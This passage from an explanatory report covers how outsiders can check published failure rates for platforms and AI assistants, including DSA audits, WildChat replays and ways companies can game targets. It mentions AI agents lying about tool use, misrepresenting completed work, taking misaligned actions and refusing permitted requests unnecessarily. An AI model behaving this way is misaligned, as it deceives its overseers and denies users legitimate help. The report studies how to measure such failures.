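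Harmful actions may also cluster, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions can repeat the same mistake. If 10,000 random tasks contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.03% of tasks. Treating the 2 million actions in those tasks as independent would give a limit of 0.00015% of actions. But if a failed task typically contains 20 harmful actions, the limit for actions should be 20 times as high, or 0.003%.

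Long tasks make reweighting harder too. If an altered model is 10% more likely than the original to take each of 200 steps, it is about 190 million times as likely to take the whole sequence. The few sequences with the largest weights could then dominate the estimate.

OpenAI's experiment with simulated tools covered about 120,000 Codex sessions. Even if OpenAI had found no cases of a failure, it could have ruled out only rates above 2.5 per 100,000 sessions, by the rule of three. The sample also left out sessions for which OpenAI did not have the complete state of the code.

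OpenAI had refined the instructions for both the simulator and the judging model over eight rounds, so the best simulations fooled a judge that had also been tuned. Each of the simulator's aids improved realism on its own. For example, the record of the original session let the simulator reproduce service outages, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

Williams and colleagues note that this record is less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. A rare failure may begin that way, and the judge's average score does not show how realistic the simulation is in those cases.

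## Who can check the figures

A published rate can be wrong even when the company acted honestly. To check one, an outsider can ask whether the method is sound, whether the company followed it, and whether someone else who drew and labelled a new sample would get about the same rate. A statistician can judge the method from a written description. Checking whether the company followed it requires access to records and code, and repeating the measurement requires access to the content itself.

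### Three reviews of platform figures

Facebook set up the panel of outside experts that examined its metrics in 2018 and 2019. According to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), the panel had seven academic members, who received a fixed fee before they began so that their pay could not depend on their conclusions. They studied confidential descriptions of how Facebook sampled and labelled content, and questioned its engineers and data scientists. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) says that the members had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the metrics.

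The panel found the metrics reasonable. According to Plumb, it also thought Facebook's system for auditing its reviewers' accuracy was well designed "if executed as described". The panel did not test whether Facebook executed it that way.

One of the panel's 15 recommendations was to report removals as a share of all estimated violating content, which would be close to recall. Facebook replied that this required estimating the number of violating posts, and that its samples of views were badly suited to this. A few posts attract a large share of views, so the estimate would be very uncertain. The samples would also miss posts that nobody viewed, including those Facebook removed before anyone saw them. Facebook would have needed a separate labelling programme, which it did not consider a priority. The panel also asked Facebook to release anonymised or aggregated data behind the metrics, and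 Facebook said it was exploring ways to do so.

Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review YouTube's Violative View Rate. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes a stratified sample. YouTube divides views into four groups by the video's risk score, plus a fifth for videos without a score. It samples thousands of views a day and adjusts how many come from each group based on violation rates over the previous 90 days.

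Barnett tested whether five groups were enough. In an invented population with a rate of 0.2%, a daily sample of 4,000 views gave a standard error of 0.054 percentage points. Splitting each of the four scored groups in two reduced the standard error by only 4%. He concluded that the method was "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound".

His example also allows a rough check of YouTube's published margins. Averaging 91 daily estimates, each with that standard error, gives a quarterly margin of about ±0.011 percentage points. This is close to the ±0.010 that YouTube reported for a rate of 0.18%, so the published margin is plausible for the method Barnett describes.

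Barnett did not have YouTube's underlying data or code, and he did not evaluate the quality of its reviewers' work. He thought labelling mistakes were unlikely to be common, because reviewers could consult colleagues and received feedback. But even uncommon mistakes can distort a rate as low as 0.18%. If reviewers wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 permitted views as violating, those mistakes would make up more than a quarter of the measured rate. Barnett's conclusion also misstates the rate as about 0.01%, although his table gives 0.18%. He may have confused the rate with its margin of error.

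Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its enforcement report for the fourth quarter of 2021. In an opinion published in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, EY concluded that Meta had suitable controls and had calculated the metrics according to its stated criteria. EY examined evidence for the figures themselves, which neither the panel nor Barnett had done. But it stated that it was giving no opinion on how Meta identified, labelled or acted on violating content. It also warned that different acceptable measurement techniques could produce materially different results.

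Meta reported a hate speech prevalence of 0.02–0.03% on Facebook for that quarter. If its labellers had missed half of the hate speech in the sample and made no other mistakes, the true figure would have been 0.04–0.06%, and EY could still have given the same opinion.

| Review | Who paid | What the reviewers examined | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory group, 2019 | Facebook | Descriptions of the methods, detailed breakdowns of the figures | Underlying data, whether Facebook followed the methods |
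| Barnett, 2021 | Google | Sampling design | Data, code, quality of labels |
| EY, 2022 | Meta | Controls and calculations for one quarter | Labels and enforcement decisions |

None of the three reviews included drawing a new sample of views and labelling it independently.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to be independently audited every year. The companies choose and pay their auditors, although the law prohibits conflicts of interest and limits how long an auditor can work for the same company. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) compares the task to auditing a bank, where auditors examine the procedures for spotting suspicious payments instead of reviewing every payment. But platform auditors don't have standards developed over decades, as financial auditors do. Zornetta studied the audit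 reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant discrepancies in how these services carried out their transparency duties.

Auditors did little independent testing for the first audit reports, published in late 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives the example of EY's check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content. EY described inspecting "a submission" and gave no sign that it had tried many reports of different kinds. It also let Meta define ambiguous terms in the law, so it could end up auditing Facebook against Meta's own interpretation. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all declined to give an opinion on the design and operation of the platforms' algorithmic systems.

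Auditors also gave no opinion on some obligations that the European Commission was investigating. For Facebook, EY left out the duty to send moderation decisions to the EU's public database and researchers' access to public data. KPMG left out researcher access for TikTok. The auditors argued that the investigations might produce contrary evidence, but readers were left without an audit opinion on some of the duties most in doubt.

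X's auditor, FTI Consulting, examined the company's assessment of systemic risks despite an open investigation and documented shortcomings. X was the only company to receive negative opinions on its systemic risk duties in the first round of audits, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Holznagel notes that X may comply less than other platforms, but a more demanding auditor may explain part of the difference.

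In the second round, 19 platforms received negative overall opinions, one received a positive opinion and one received a positive opinion with comments, according to Compact (2026). Of the opinions on individual obligations, 79% were positive, up from 72%, and 6% were negative, down from 11%. The overall results look worse because a platform can pass most obligations and still receive a negative overall opinion for failing a few. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* lists transparency reporting among the recurring problems.

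These percentages measure compliance with legal duties, not how often a platform's moderation is wrong. The audits also lag behind the figures. According to Google, EY completed its second audit of YouTube in August 2025, for the year ending that May, so the audit could not have covered the precision and recall that YouTube reported for the second half of 2025.

Outside groups can test some results themselves. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported in *Rights without reach* (2025) that removal rates for illegal content were low on YouTube and TikTok, had declined on Meta's platforms, and were high on X. X's high removal rates are consistent with its poor audit results, because the audits covered a much wider range of duties. HateAid's tests do not estimate prevalence, because they do not use a random sample of what users saw.

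The DSA also gives researchers a right to publicly accessible data and lets vetted researchers request other data to study systemic risks. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data.

Even a very large dataset can give the wrong prevalence if the company leaves out part of the content. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* considers a Facebook dataset of shared links. To protect privacy, Facebook added random noise to the figures and included only links with at least 100 public shares. Suppose half of all views go to links that meet that threshold and half go to less popular links, and that false news accounts for 5% of views in the first group and 1% in the second. The true share would be 3%, but a researcher using the dataset would find about 5%.

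### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders cannot sample private conversations with an assistant, but they can replay public ones. The WildChat collection contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 by volunteers who received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published.

Williams and colleagues tested whether such old conversations could predict how often newer models would misbehave. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final response in 100,000 random WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI replayed its own recent conversations. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical WildChat estimate would be about 4 or 24, while one from recent conversations would be about 6 or 18. The WildChat estimates were also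 right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a related analysis of five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, or to challenge a published rate that was a hundred times too low. The predictions are far too imprecise to confirm that a company had cut its failures by 30%.

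OpenAI's researchers also had advantages that outsiders lack. They ran the models with the live product's safeguards, which a researcher using the developer interface may not be able to reproduce. They used the same graders for both sets of responses, and those graders could read the models' private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning, the average error for misaligned actions rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference could be due to chance.

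The method worked much worse for agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat has few agent conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. The real rates used for comparison also came from ChatGPT, where long agent tasks are much rarer than in Codex, so the results provide little evidence of how well WildChat would predict a coding agent's behaviour.

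It is also unclear whether the method works for other companies. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, and people may ask other assistants for different things. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Their ranking of 11 of these models nearly matched the ranking from published results of Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool. But the failure rates could be wrong even if the ranking is correct, and the researchers had no production data from the other companies to check them against. They acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

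Tests of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers provide a little evidence from another company. For two of the systems, the refusal rates estimated from WildChat were 1.4 and 2.6 times the rates on Anthropic's own traffic. These rates covered all refusals. Neither company has shown that WildChat can predict unnecessary refusals, a category Sheahan and Carroll didn't track.

### What laws and pledges require of AI companies

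The DSA's strictest rules will soon apply to at least part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, with the additional duties due by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks, undergo annual audits and give researchers access to data.

It is not yet settled how far these duties cover ordinary chats. ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The right to public data will not help researchers who want to sample private chats. Vetted researchers can request non-public data, as AlgorithmWatch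 has done to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. They could similarly ask OpenAI for failure rates or a supervised sample of chats, if they could connect the request to a systemic risk.

The DSA does not explicitly require a sampled rate of harmful compliance or unnecessary refusal. The error rates it does require are for automated moderation of material that users provide, whereas an assistant's answers come from the company's own model.

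The EU's AI Act adds other duties, which, depending on the model, include risk management, transparency and technical documentation, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. A voluntary code of practice calls for developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, monitor the models after release and report serious incidents. The code does not set a standard failure rate for companies to publish.

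Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded outside evaluators. An audit may not produce a failure rate, because an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own safety plan does not need to sample any conversations. An embedded evaluator could produce one if the company lets them sample production traffic, label it and publish the result.

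Evaluators could also check a company's labels without repeating all of its work. Suppose the company labels 100,000 random responses and reports 300 failures, or 0.3%. The evaluator relabels those 300 and a random 3,000 of the rest, confirms 240 failures and finds no new ones. By the rule of three, the company may have missed up to 0.1% of the remaining responses, or about 100 failures. The true number in the sample is between 240 and about 340, or 0.24% to 0.34%. This check takes 3,300 labels instead of 100,000. Once the company has fixed the list of eligible responses, the evaluator could pick the random numbers used to draw the sample, so that the company can't choose a favourable one.

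### How a company can meet a target without improving

A company that promises to reduce a published rate has a reason to change how it measures that rate. Suppose its assistant gives 1,000 harmful answers in 10 million responses a day, or 10 per 100,000, and the company promises to halve the rate. Each measurement change in the table lowers the rate without changing the assistant's answers.

| Change | Calculation | Published rate per 100,000 | Disclosure that would expose it |
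|---|---:|---:|---|
| New rules permit 30% of the harmful answers | 700 / 10 million | 7.0 | Rates for one sample under both sets of rules |
| A more lenient grader misses 30% of them | 700 / 10 million | 7.0 | Old and new graders' labels for one sample, with independent checks |
| The company excludes a product with 5% of responses and 35% of harmful answers | 650 / 9.5 million | 6.8 | A list of excluded products, with their traffic and failure rates |
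| All three | 319 / 9.5 million | 3.4 | All of the above |

No single change meets the target of 5, but together the changes cut the published rate by two thirds. The last row assumes that the rule change and the lenient grader affect the same share of harmful answers in every product.

A company may have good reasons for any of these changes. A rule may have been too strict, a new grader may wrongly flag less content, and privacy commitments may rule out sampling some products. OpenAI, for example, lists what its deployment simulation study excludes. Readers still need to know how much a change affected the figure. In 2019, Facebook's advisory panel recommended that the company account for changes to its rules when reporting metrics. Facebook agreed that this was important, but Meta's comparison of prevalence before and after its 2025 rule changes did not show how much of the difference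 came from the new rules.

A company can also add harmless responses to the denominator. If the assistant in the example began writing titles for users' chats, and the company counted 10 million of these titles a day as responses, the rate would fall to the target of 5 per 100,000. Publishing the number of responses of each type would reveal this.

Making the assistant refuse more often can reduce harmful compliance, but it can also block more permitted requests. Suppose the company halves harmful answers from 1,000 to 500 a day this way, and unnecessary refusals rise from about 30,000 to 90,000. The company would meet its target, but it would wrongly refuse 120 more requests for every harmful answer it prevented. Readers would notice only if it published both rates.

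Failure rates can vary so much from week to week that a company could also choose which week to report after seeing the results, and present normal variation as an improvement. It could prevent this by publishing the sampling dates, rules, grader version and included products before it collects the data, much as OpenAI registered its tests of deployment simulation in advance. If it later had to change any of these, it could measure one period with both the old and new methods and publish both results.
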